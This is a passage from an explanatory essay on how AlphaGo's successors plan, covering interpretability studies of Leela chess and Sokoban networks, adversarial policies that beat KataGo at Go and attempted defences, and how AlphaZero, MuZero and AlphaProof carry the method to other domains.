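Sandmann and colleagues then steered the activations of the second-to-last layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Shifts in random directions helped much less.

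This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that the preference is a fault. Puzzles usually reward aggression, so a more aggressive network would do better on them anyway. With the same steering, the network also solved 34% of the separate set of puzzles whose solutions no layer had found, so the steering did more than restore solutions that the last layers had discarded. A better puzzle score doesn't necessarily mean stronger play, as Miłosz and colleagues found with their puzzle-trained network.

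Search corrects most of these mistakes. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses to produce training data, it gave an average of 93% of its visits to the correct move in the forgotten puzzles. The network's value estimate was also more reliable than its policy. In 97% of these puzzles, it was higher after the correct move than after the move the policy had chosen. Even one explicit step of look-ahead therefore adds information in these positions that the policy's single evaluation leaves out.

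### A checkmate in one that a network missed

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* follows the calculation in a newer Leela network in more detail. The researchers approximated every layer with simpler components called *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features have a recognisable meaning. For example, one marks the squares that an opposing rook defends along a rank, and it matched that description in 99.3% of the cases tested.

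In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop. The network gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Miłosz and colleagues' results on mates in one suggest that such failures are rare.

The researchers first tested whether the network's choice of move depended on the supporting bishop. Three features on the bishop's square carried information about its control of h7, and strongly suppressing them reduced the mating move's probability to 0.7%. They then copied the feature for rook defence onto h7, as if a black rook were guarding the square, and the probability fell to 9.3%. The network's choice thus depended on the bishop's support and the absence of a defending rook, both of which the checkmate requires.

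The mistake also depended on an irrelevant white pawn on g2. When this pawn was removed, the mating move rose to 91.7%, and suppressing the feature that detects it had almost the same effect. The researchers trace the mistake to an exaggerated concern with defence. This agrees with what Sandmann and colleagues found in an older network, although the explanation is based on only one position.

The researchers also compared the 100 most influential features behind each of the network's two highest-scoring moves, over many positions. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of all the features in either set. The overlap was under 2% when one move scored clearly higher. The network therefore seems to process candidate moves largely in parallel, in line with Cruz's finding that the main attention head handled two lines separately. The separation is partly due to the network's design,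 which scores each move from its start and end squares.

### Sokoban agents that learned without search

Leela's networks learned by imitating a tree search, so their look-ahead could be a compressed copy of that search. The puzzle game Sokoban can be used to test whether a network learns to look ahead without a search to imitate. The player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before the player notices.

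Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a program that learned Sokoban from rewards across 250 million moves, with no search and no explicit model of the rules. Its network has a memory and runs its three layers three times before each move. Earlier researchers had found that such programs played better when given extra rounds of calculation before a move, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it.

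Bush and colleagues say a program plans if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. They looked for plans in the memory at each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and another the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each could also predict that this would never happen. The smallest probes used only the 32 memory values at the square itself, and they did far better than probes given the raw board.

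The predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. As the network calculated, several paths grew at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one case the network first laid out a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues liken the process to a search that works from both ends at once.

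The probes alone would not establish planning, because a probe might also learn to predict the behaviour of a program that reacted to each position by habit. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the planned paths in the memory and found that they could steer the program into carrying out different plans. The paths also appeared at the same stage of training at which the program became able to benefit from extra calculation.

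*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Sokoban network of this kind builds its paths. Certain parts of the memory represent pushes in a given direction, and activity at a square means that a box there should be pushed that way. Learned filters then extend a path to neighbouring squares. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases its last steps, so another route can replace it. On boards larger than those in training, the plans faded after about 10 to 15 squares.

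This is the clearest evidence here that a network can learn to plan without a search to imitate, because both the plan and how it grows are visible. It also shows how closely a learned planner can depend on the size of its training problems. A conventional search program could handle a larger board by running for longer, but this network's signal weakened with distance.

### How much of this applies to AlphaGo

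None of these studies examined AlphaGo's own networks. McGrath and colleagues came closest by studying an AlphaZero network with the same basic design as AlphaGo Zero's, but it played chess, and they did not change its activations to see whether its play changed.

In Leela's transformer, any square can pass information to any other within one layer. AlphaGo Zero's layers combined each point only with its immediate neighbours, so information travelled one point per layer. A network with 20 residual blocks has about 40 such layers, and crossing a 19 by 19 board takes 18 steps, so a signal could cross the board about twice in one evaluation, or about four times in the network with 40 blocks. If AlphaGo Zero's network learned to look ahead, it couldn't have used a single direct link between distant points, like the one Jenner and colleagues found. The Sokoban network also passes information between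 neighbouring squares, but it can keep extending a plan by reusing its layers, which AlphaGo Zero's network couldn't do within an evaluation.

Ladders, chases that can run across the whole board, would be a natural test of long-range planning. AlphaGo Fan's program calculated ladders by rule and gave its networks the results, but AlphaGo Zero received no such help. Researchers could test whether a raw Go network represents a distant stone that would break the ladder, and whether changing that representation changes the move, as Jenner and colleagues did for the rook on h4. Sandmann and colleagues cite one earlier study that applied a logit lens to Leela Zero, a superhuman Go network, but it measured only how much the middle layers' predictions differed from the final ones.

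## Attacks that make superhuman Go programs lose

Outside researchers could never run AlphaGo, so they couldn't look for its weaknesses by playing it thousands of times. They can with KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. KataGo trains the way AlphaZero did, but its network also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, which speeds up learning. According to Wu's paper, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo learns about 50 times as efficiently as ELF OpenGo, Facebook's recreation of AlphaZero.

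In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beats KataGo in nearly every game, even when KataGo searches enough to be superhuman. The opponent plays Go so badly that a novice can beat it.

### Training an opponent against one program

Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its weights. They kept KataGo fixed and trained only the attacker, using a search that differs from AlphaZero's on the opponent's turns. AlphaZero's search looks for the opponent's best reply, whereas the attacker's search draws a reply from KataGo's own policy network. If *w*(*s*) is the attacker's expected result from position *s* and *p* is KataGo's policy, then on KataGo's turns

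*w*(*s*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *s*) · *w*(*f*(*s*, *a*)).

Suppose an attacker's move loses to only one reply, and KataGo's network gives that reply a probability of 2%. The move's value is −1 against perfect play, but its expected value against KataGo's raw network is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = +0.96. The attacker therefore learns moves that work against KataGo, even if they would lose to perfect play.

The attacker's network started from random weights and would have lost every game against the full program. Wang and colleagues therefore began with old, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker was winning often enough. In the later stages, they gradually increased KataGo's search to as many as 131,072 simulations per move.

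Wang and colleagues' first attack exploited the end of the game. KataGo passed while the attacker still had stray stones in KataGo's territory, the attacker passed too, and the automatic scoring gave the attacker the win. After its last move, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of these games. The attack won 99.9% of games against the raw network, but it failed once KataGo ran 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, which blocked the attack completely, and trained a new attacker against the patched program.

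The second attacker found the *cyclic attack*. Its training took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It played about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

### What happens on the board

In Go, a group's *liberties* are the empty points next to it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo played Black and the attacker played White.

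1. White opened with poor moves. Before move 10, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning had passed 90%.
2. From move 20, White built a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group was dead, meaning that Black could capture it whatever White did. Black surrounded it with a chain of stones that bent round and joined up with itself, forming a ring.
3. From move 74, White gradually surrounded the ring from the outside, over more than a hundred moves. The ring now had white stones both inside and outside it.
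4. Black could have saved the ring with one simple move at any time before White's move 189. KataGo kept playing elsewhere.
5. After move 189 the ring could not escape, and Black had no way to make up the loss in the remaining 109 moves.

Wang and colleagues think that even a player with a few months' experience might have found the saving move. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of such a game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. In the sample games on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, where KataGo used 4,096 simulations, the attacker won eight by between 47.5 and 133.5 points and lost two by more than 150.

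Wu suspects that the cause is the way the network counts liberties. Its layers pass information between neighbouring points, and information that travels round a ring may return to its starting point and be treated as new. The network would then count the same liberties several times and overrate the ring's safety. To test whether the ring shape matters, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of one or two stones, which broke the ring without changing the safety of any group. KataGo's evaluation changed greatly. This shows that the shape triggers the error, but not that double counting is the reason.

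The attacker reached only about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, in over 2,300 games on the KGS server. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices beat the attacker, so no set of Elo ratings can describe all three results.

### Ten million simulations per move

The table shows the attacker's results as KataGo searched more. The attacker always used 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate | 95% interval |
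| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

Search helped KataGo, but slowly. With ten million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost most of its games.

To see how search helps, Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo, with 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win. With 5,000 simulations it found a winning move in two of them, and with 500,000 in eight. These positions came from games against an earlier attacker that had trained against less search. The final attacker set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million simulations, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. Wang and colleagues also took five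 positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations and reran it with a billion. It chose a losing move in all five.

Eight moves is a short distance to look ahead for a program that examines a billion positions. KataGo probably misses the trap because its network rates the ring as safe in almost every position the search reaches, so a move that saves the ring looks no better than one that gains a few points elsewhere. Averaging over simulations can't remove an error that all these positions share. Theorists had already constructed games in which sampling misses a forced loss, and the cyclic attacker found such positions in ordinary Go through legal moves.

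People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, learned it by studying the attacker's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, which ran a version of KataGo, and also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero with each program running 100,000 simulations per move.

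Other programs trained by self-play share the weakness. The attacker had trained only against KataGo, yet it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People have since used cyclic attacks to beat several other leading programs. Wang and colleagues report that Timbers and colleagues also trained an attacker against a private copy of AlphaZero. That attacker won 90% of games against the raw network and 65% when AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move.

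### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions, picked by hand by Wu, in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won only about 6% of games against the network playing without search, and none of 50 when KataGo ran 32 simulations per move. But after about 1,150 more processor-days of training against the newer networks, the attacker was winning again.

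*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. The table includes the May 2023 result from Wang and colleagues.

| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
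| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show whether KataGo got easier or harder to beat over time. The December 2023 network lost only 27% of its games to its cyclic attacker at 65,536 simulations. The May 2024 result is striking because KataGo's developers had added positions from the two December attacks to its training in February.

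The *gift attack* exploits the rule against repeating an earlier board position, rather than a ring of stones. KataGo gives up two stones to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research group FAR AI, describes how this revives a whole group of the attacker's stones. In a comment on the summary, KataGo's developer said that the network's output in these positions doesn't change when the repetition rule does. The rule almost never matters, so the network probably learned to ignore it. The error is only two or three moves deep, and search corrects it more easily than the error behind the cyclic attack.

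For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, nine times. The final KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, but one more round of attack produced the 42% in the table. That attacker's training used about a quarter as much computing as the defender's. A separate attacker, from outside the nine rounds, needed less than 5% as much to win 81% of games at 512 simulations, though it almost never won at 4,096. This defence made attacks harder but did not prevent them.

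The third defence tested whether the type of network caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring points, with a transformer. They trained it by self-play until it was roughly as strong as top professionals at 32,768 simulations per move. It still lost to a cyclic attack, so the original layers can't be the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself gets little training on positions that both sides avoid.

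A mixture of the two network types has done better in one test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on human games and had them play the original attacker from positions that already contained a ring. The network with ordinary layers lost 70% of these games and the mixed one lost 24%. But Ju and colleagues didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, and in the other studies a new attacker broke each defence.

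At the end of 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed adversarial attacks and ladders as weaknesses of programs trained with AlphaZero's method.

### Ladders and other long forced sequences

In a ladder, one player chases a group that has two liberties. The chaser fills one, the group extends by a stone and has two again, and the chase moves one step diagonally across the board. If the group reaches the edge, it runs out of room and dies. If it meets a stone of its own color first, it escapes, leaving the chaser's stones full of weaknesses.

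Ladders test planning directly because each side has only one sensible move at every step, so a player only needs to follow a single continuation to its end. A player can't determine the result by recognizing patterns near the start of the ladder, because it may depend on one stone on the far side of the board. Facebook AI (2019) notes that human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead in this way, and beginners learn to do it early.

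Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero learned openings, capturing races and the endgame first and ladders only "much later in training". Facebook's team then tested ELF OpenGo on 100 ladders. According to the passage quoted in the forum thread *Elf OpenGo paper released*, raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally improved its play but did not stop the mistakes. Facebook AI thinks the network probably learned ladders by brute force, one length at a time, without learning the general rule.

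If the search followed only the ladder, it would reach the end of a 30-move ladder in 30 simulations, so 1,600 would be plenty. But it also explores other moves at every step. If 20% of the simulations left the ladder at each move, only 0.8³⁰ of them, or about 0.1%, would reach the end. That is about 2 simulations out of 1,600 or 8 out of 6,400, too few to change an average much.

KataGo avoids the problem because its code works out ladders by rule and gives the network the answer, much as AlphaGo Fan's did. This makes the program stronger, but a person had to identify the weakness and supply the planning, which nobody could have done for the cyclic attack before knowing about it.

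Ju and colleagues trained a probe on each of their two networks to predict whether the group in a ladder would escape. Half of the ladders succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe was right 59% of the time on the network with ordinary layers and 80% on the mixed network. Ju and colleagues did not test whether the networks use this information to choose moves.

KataGo also struggles with another long sequence, even when no opponent has been trained to exploit it. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black has several columns of stones, with a gap of two empty points between neighbouring columns. Black can win simply by filling the other point whenever White plays in a gap, and closing any open gap otherwise. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. A single wrong answer is enough to lose, so a player who answers correctly 95% of the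 time loses 40% of the games that require ten answers.

### What the failures count against

These results count against the claim that search is enough. At 10 million simulations per move, KataGo was far stronger than any human by the usual measures, yet it lost most of its games to an opponent that used 600. Giving the attacker more than 600 simulations didn't help, so it wasn't winning by looking further ahead. KataGo's search relied on a network that misjudged which groups were safe. AlphaGo's overestimate of its winning chances after Lee Sedol's move 78 may have had a similar cause, though it lasted only about eight moves.

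The failures are even harder to reconcile with a general ability to plan. KataGo is excellent at ordinary capturing races, in which two groups compete to remove each other's liberties first. A player who understood why a group lives or dies could apply that to a ring. According to its developer's comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's skill doesn't carry over well enough because the network sees too few rings in self-play. A general planner should also see through a trap this simple, since a single move would often have saved the ring.

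KataGo had been public for three years, with professionals and enthusiasts using it constantly, before anyone exploited its weakness with rings. Defenders of these programs can therefore argue that ordinary opponents never set such traps. That is a good reason to keep trusting KataGo's ratings against normal players, but it doesn't support the planning explanation, because a general ability to plan should also work in unfamiliar positions.

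Humans have blind spots too, and the comparison is unfair to KataGo in one respect. The attacker played about a million games against a program that could not learn from its losses, while a professional who lost a ring once would watch for it in the next game. Perhaps a million games against a professional who never adapted would also reveal a reliable trick. But Pelrine learned the attack from game records alone, and beginners can avoid the mistakes it exploits. Players would probably have found a human weakness of that kind over centuries of play.

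The most promising reply is that training narrows the weakness. The original attacker won 94% of its games at 4,096 simulations after about 1,200 processor-days. From the trend in their results, Wang and colleagues guess that winning more than 90% against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 processor-days. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. With enough rounds, attacking KataGo might take too much computing to be practical. So far, though, each round has mostly taught the network to handle the rings it trained on, and new attackers have won with rings of a different size or with different stones inside.

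## How far the method carries beyond Go

KataGo's trouble with rings shows how badly a trained Go program can handle unusual positions in Go, but how well the training method works elsewhere is a separate question. DeepMind has reused AlphaGo Zero's method for chess, video games and mathematical proofs, each of which lacks something that Go provides. Comparing them helps to show which convenient features of Go the method depends on.

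### What DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it was given some knowledge of Go. In their paper on the program, Silver and colleagues list this knowledge and say that anyone applying the program to another game would have to replace it.

The rules of the game matter most. During each search, the program used them to work out the position after every move it considered, list the legal moves there, and score any game that reached its end.

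Chinese, Japanese and Korean scoring all assume that the players have settled the borders of their territory before they stop. An untrained program that plays at random may stop at any point, so DeepMind trained the program with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give every final board a definite score. DeepMind used Chinese rules for tournaments. The first attack on KataGo, which won by leaving stray stones on the board, exploited automatic scoring of this kind.

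Silver and colleagues also list the shape of the board and its symmetries among the features of Go that suited the method. The network took in the position as a 19 by 19 image and used the same pattern detectors at every point. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't affect play, so each position could appear in training in eight versions, and the search evaluated each new position in a randomly chosen orientation. The network's input also showed every position from the side of the player to move, so it didn't have to learn the game separately for each colour.

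All earlier Go programs had used the rule of thumb never to fill one's own *eye*, an empty point that helps keep a group alive. DeepMind left this rule out of AlphaGo Zero, so the program had to learn for itself that filling its own eye is usually a terrible move.

AlphaGo Zero had other advantages. Its network design came from image recognition, where engineers had spent years improving it. DeepMind tuned the search constants automatically, using a network from a preliminary run, and tuned them again for the 40-day run. Self-play also generated games quickly, since a 150-move game took one minute at 0.4 seconds per move and many games could run at once. Silver and colleagues write that their approach applies most directly to zero-sum games with perfect information, such as Go.

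Other tasks offer only some of these advantages.

| Task | Exact rules for looking ahead | Whole situation visible | Automatic score | Equal opponent for self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go, chess, shogi | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the end | Yes |
| Atari video games | Only by running the game itself | Mostly | Yes, often during play | No |
| StarCraft II | Only by running the game itself | No | Yes, at the end | Yes |
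| Formal mathematical proof | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the proof is complete | No |
| Scientific hypothesis | No | No | No, it needs an experiment | No |

### Chess and shogi

Chess and shogi share most of Go's advantages for the method but suit its neural network less well. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues explain that Go's rules are the same at every point and that whether a group lives depends on neighbouring points, the kind of pattern image-recognition networks detect. In chess, a pawn may move two squares only from its starting row, castling differs between the two sides of the board, and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Chess and shogi can also end in a draw, so AlphaZero estimated the expected result instead of the chance of winning.

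Because pawns move only forwards, a chess position can't be rotated without changing its meaning. AlphaZero therefore didn't use symmetry, even in Go. Its Go version still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. This suggests that symmetry was helpful but not necessary, although AlphaZero had learned from more than four times as many games.

The engineers still had to describe each game to the network. They used 17 grids of numbers for Go and 119 for chess, including grids for castling rights, repeated positions and the number of moves without progress. They represented chess moves by combining each of the 64 squares a piece could leave with 73 ways of moving, for a total of 4,672 possible moves. In shogi, where a player can put captured pieces back on the board, the total was 11,259. These encodings contain rules but no strategy. When DeepMind tried a plain list of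 all possible moves instead, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost identical.

DeepMind used the same settings for all three games, except for the random noise added to encourage unexpected moves in self-play. It scaled that noise to the typical number of legal moves in each game.

| Game | Opponent | AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | Rating gap by the Elo formula | Self-play games | Training time |
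| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | Stockfish 8 | 28, 72, 0 | 100 | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 | 402 | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60, 0, 40 | 70 | 21 million | 34 hours |

The training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play the games. A single TPU would have needed about five years for the chess run. In the matches, each side had one minute per move. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second, or some 4 billion per minute, but had only one gigabyte of memory for storing them, so the margin in chess may overstate AlphaZero's lead. The margin in shogi is much larger, and both results leave little doubt that a method designed for Go could produce superhuman players of other board games.

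In the chess matches, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions per second while Stockfish examined nearly 900 times as many, so AlphaZero's judgement of positions must have been far better. Yet in separate tests, AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish or Elmo did. A better network made further search more useful, as it had in AlphaGo.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so these results are evidence that the training method transfers, not that a trained player does. The method had not yet been tested far from Go, because in all three games the program still had exact rules to search with and an opponent that improved as it did.

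### Searching without the rules

MuZero took away the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a program that learns its own substitute for them while it learns to play. It has three learned functions:

*s*⁰ = *h*(the position, or the recent screen images)

(*r*, *s*^*k*) = *g*(*s*^(*k*−1), *a*)

(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*^*k*)

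One function turns what the program observes into a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers with no fixed meaning. The function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible action *a*, and predicts the immediate reward *r* and the next hidden state. The function *f* gives a policy and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position. The search grows its tree by applying *g* repeatedly, so it does not use the real game after the first step.

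Training takes a stretch of a game MuZero has already played and feeds the real moves through *g* for five steps. At each step it compares the predicted policy with the share of visits the search gave each move, the predicted value with the game's later outcome, and the predicted reward with the real one. The hidden state doesn't have to look like a board. If a Go move captures ten stones, MuZero doesn't have to represent ten empty points, as long as its values and policies are accurate.

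AlphaZero's search had used the rules in three places, and MuZero replaces each of them differently.

- *Positions after a move.* The function *g* predicts the next hidden state.
- *Legal moves.* The real game still tells MuZero which moves are legal in the current position. Deeper in the tree the search allows any move, but the network soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games.
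- *The end of the game.* The search can continue past the end. Training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result there.

MuZero therefore still needs a real game to play in, with a real score. It only does without the rules while it thinks.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. In Go it was slightly stronger, although its network used 16 residual blocks per evaluation to AlphaZero's 20. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that each use of the dynamics function *g* adds to the computation already stored in the tree, so the program analyzes a position more deeply as a line gets longer. MuZero had trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but it kept pace with AlphaZero, which searches with the exact rules, at up to 10 seconds per move, so even long searches in Go did not require an exact simulator.

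### Video games and the value of search

The same method worked on 57 Atari games, which are single-player and award points during play. Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. MuZero's median score was 2,041%, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier program, which learned without a model of the game. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games.

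It needed about 20 billion screen images per game to do this, which is more than ten years of continuous play at Atari's 60 images per second. A version that reran its search on games it had already played, to get fresh training targets, reached a median of 731% after 200 million images, or 39 days of play. The best earlier program had reached 431% with the same amount of play.

Search during play mattered much less in Atari than in Go. MuZero's scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. It already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. This fits Hamrick and colleagues' finding that MuZero's search helped mainly during training.

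Two further experiments on the game Ms. Pac-Man support that reading. In one, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced search-based training with Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action directly from rewards. With the same network size and amount of training, Q-learning improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. In the other, they varied the number of simulations per move during training, then tested every network with 50 simulations per move. Networks trained with more simulations improved faster, but even a network trained with only six per move, too few to try all eight available actions, learned to play effectively.

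Extra search improved MuZero's play less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because a single oversight can lose a game of Go but rarely loses an Atari game. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest a different reason, that MuZero's model was probably less accurate for Atari. Later researchers have tested that explanation directly.

### What MuZero's model captures

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues trained small versions of MuZero on 9 by 9 Go, Gomoku and three Atari games. They added a *decoder*, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen, to see what the program predicted would happen. The decoder had little overall effect on playing strength.

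In the two board games, the decoded pictures were accurate a few steps ahead but blurred by the twentieth step. In the Atari games, errors in small moving objects appeared much sooner. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the decoder failed to show the ball even before the model had predicted anything. Errors were larger for positions from early in training, which the final network no longer encountered.

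A search tree in Gomoku also contained impossible positions. In one, a stone was placed on an occupied point. In another, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The value estimate still correctly favoured Black, and the estimates generally stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of a game.

MuZero can play well in spite of these errors because they tend to cancel in its search, as they do in AlphaZero's. Suppose four positions along a line have value errors of +0.3, −0.2, +0.1 and −0.25. A typical error is about 0.2, but they average only about −0.01. Guei and colleagues measured an effect of this kind in Go, where values averaged along lines of 15 or 30 positions were much more accurate than single predictions.

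Their theoretical argument assumes that errors cancel in the long run, but KataGo's errors about rings did not. Guei and colleagues found a milder case in Pong, where the estimates were consistently too high or too low and averaging them made no significant difference. This did no harm because the game was easy enough.

More search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, probably because more of the search relied on inaccurate predictions. The networks in this study had only two or three residual blocks and trained with fewer than 20 simulations per move, so a stronger MuZero's performance would probably fall less. In DeepMind's own Atari tests, very long searches reduced the score only slightly.

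A model may predict its own program's games well and still be poor at finding better ways to play. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested this on Breakout and two control problems, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft). They trained 80 MuZero agents and compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward actually received.

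Predictions were accurate for one or two steps, but errors grew with every further step and were largest for sequences that the agent itself would rarely choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training inaccurately evaluated the better policies that the same agents learned later. If the model assigns a low value to a good plan, searching more deeply in the model won't find that plan.

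He and colleagues tested how much planning the model could support on its own by removing the rest of MuZero's guidance. They gave every action the same prior and replaced the value network with random playouts inside the model. In Cart Pole, this search did much worse than the same search using the real game as its simulator. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely. Restoring the learned priors made the model more useful in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, partly because the priors kept the search among familiar actions, where the model's predictions are most accurate.

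Whether AlphaGo's successors plan in a general way depends partly on how they handle unfamiliar moves. AlphaZero can try a strange move and use the rules to work out what follows, even if its network then misjudges the resulting position. MuZero may get both the result and its value wrong, because it relies on a learned model, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that such models can be biased. MuZero's look-ahead is most reliable in situations similar to those it has already met. That is enough to refine a skill, but it makes new plans harder to discover, because the program hasn't tried them much.

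Engineers have nevertheless found uses for MuZero outside games. Guei and colleagues cite work on video compression and on how computer programs arrange data in memory. In both, a computer can try a decision and measure the result, so training still has an automatic score.

### Games with hidden information

Schrittwieser and colleagues state that MuZero doesn't directly address games such as poker, in which players can't see everything. Rock-paper-scissors shows why AlphaGo's kind of search has trouble with them. Suppose one player writes down a choice and the other answers without seeing it. A search that treats this as a game with turns and full information finds that each choice has a winning reply, so it rates all three at −1, a loss for the first player. The true value is 0, which the first player can guarantee on average by choosing at random, with each option equally likely.

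Letting the search predict the opponent's replies from its own policy network doesn't solve the problem, because AlphaGo's search still looks for the single best move when the player needs the right mixture of moves. In rock-paper-scissors, if the network plays rock 40% of the time and the other two 30% each, paper has an expected result of 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1, rock has 0 and scissors has −0.1. The search gives most of its visits to paper, and training makes the network prefer paper too. The search then favors scissors, and after that rock, so the policy can keep cycling.

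Search can work under these conditions if its designers rebuild it, as Brown's team did for poker. Other programs won long games with hidden information without using a search tree. OpenAI Five played the team video game Dota 2, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only the parts of the map near their own forces. Schrittwieser and colleagues count both among the breakthroughs of *model-free* reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards without a model for looking ahead. Plaat lists StarCraft and poker among the games in which self-play led to breakthroughs.

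A game of StarCraft II requires thousands of small decisions, and an early choice about what to build can decide a battle many minutes later. AlphaStar's success is therefore good evidence that a network can learn to act on long-delayed consequences without explicit search, at least within one game. It supports the intuition explanation more than the search explanation. But it isn't a clean test of planning, because a computer can win some battles by giving faster and more precise orders than a person, and the final result doesn't show how much of a victory came from strategy.

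These results also show that self-play, which AlphaGo Zero combined with tree search, carried over to games with hidden information much more easily than tree search did. Self-play has weaker theoretical guarantees in these games, and the weakest in team games like Dota 2, but an opponent of similar strength still provides useful feedback throughout training.

### A proof checker in place of the rules

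Mathematical proof, like Go, has exact rules, but it has no opponent. Hassabis calls DeepMind's AlphaProof the "most direct descendant" of AlphaGo's architecture. It combines language models with AlphaZero's learning and search algorithms, and it learned to prove formal statements, which are written in a language so precise that a program called a proof checker can verify every step of a proof.

A proof can be pictured as a game. The position is the list of statements that still need proving. A move is a proof step that either replaces one of them with simpler ones or proves it outright. The player wins when the list is empty. For example, in a proof that *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*, the game starts with that claim as the only statement on the list.

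1. The first move splits the claim into two cases, *n* = 2*k* and *n* = 2*k* + 1. Two statements now remain.
2. In the even case, *n*² + *n* = 2*k*(2*k* + 1), which is a multiple of 2, so this statement is done.
3. In the odd case, *n*² + *n* = (2*k* + 1)(2*k* + 2) = 2(2*k* + 1)(*k* + 1), which is also a multiple of 2. The list is empty and the proof is complete.

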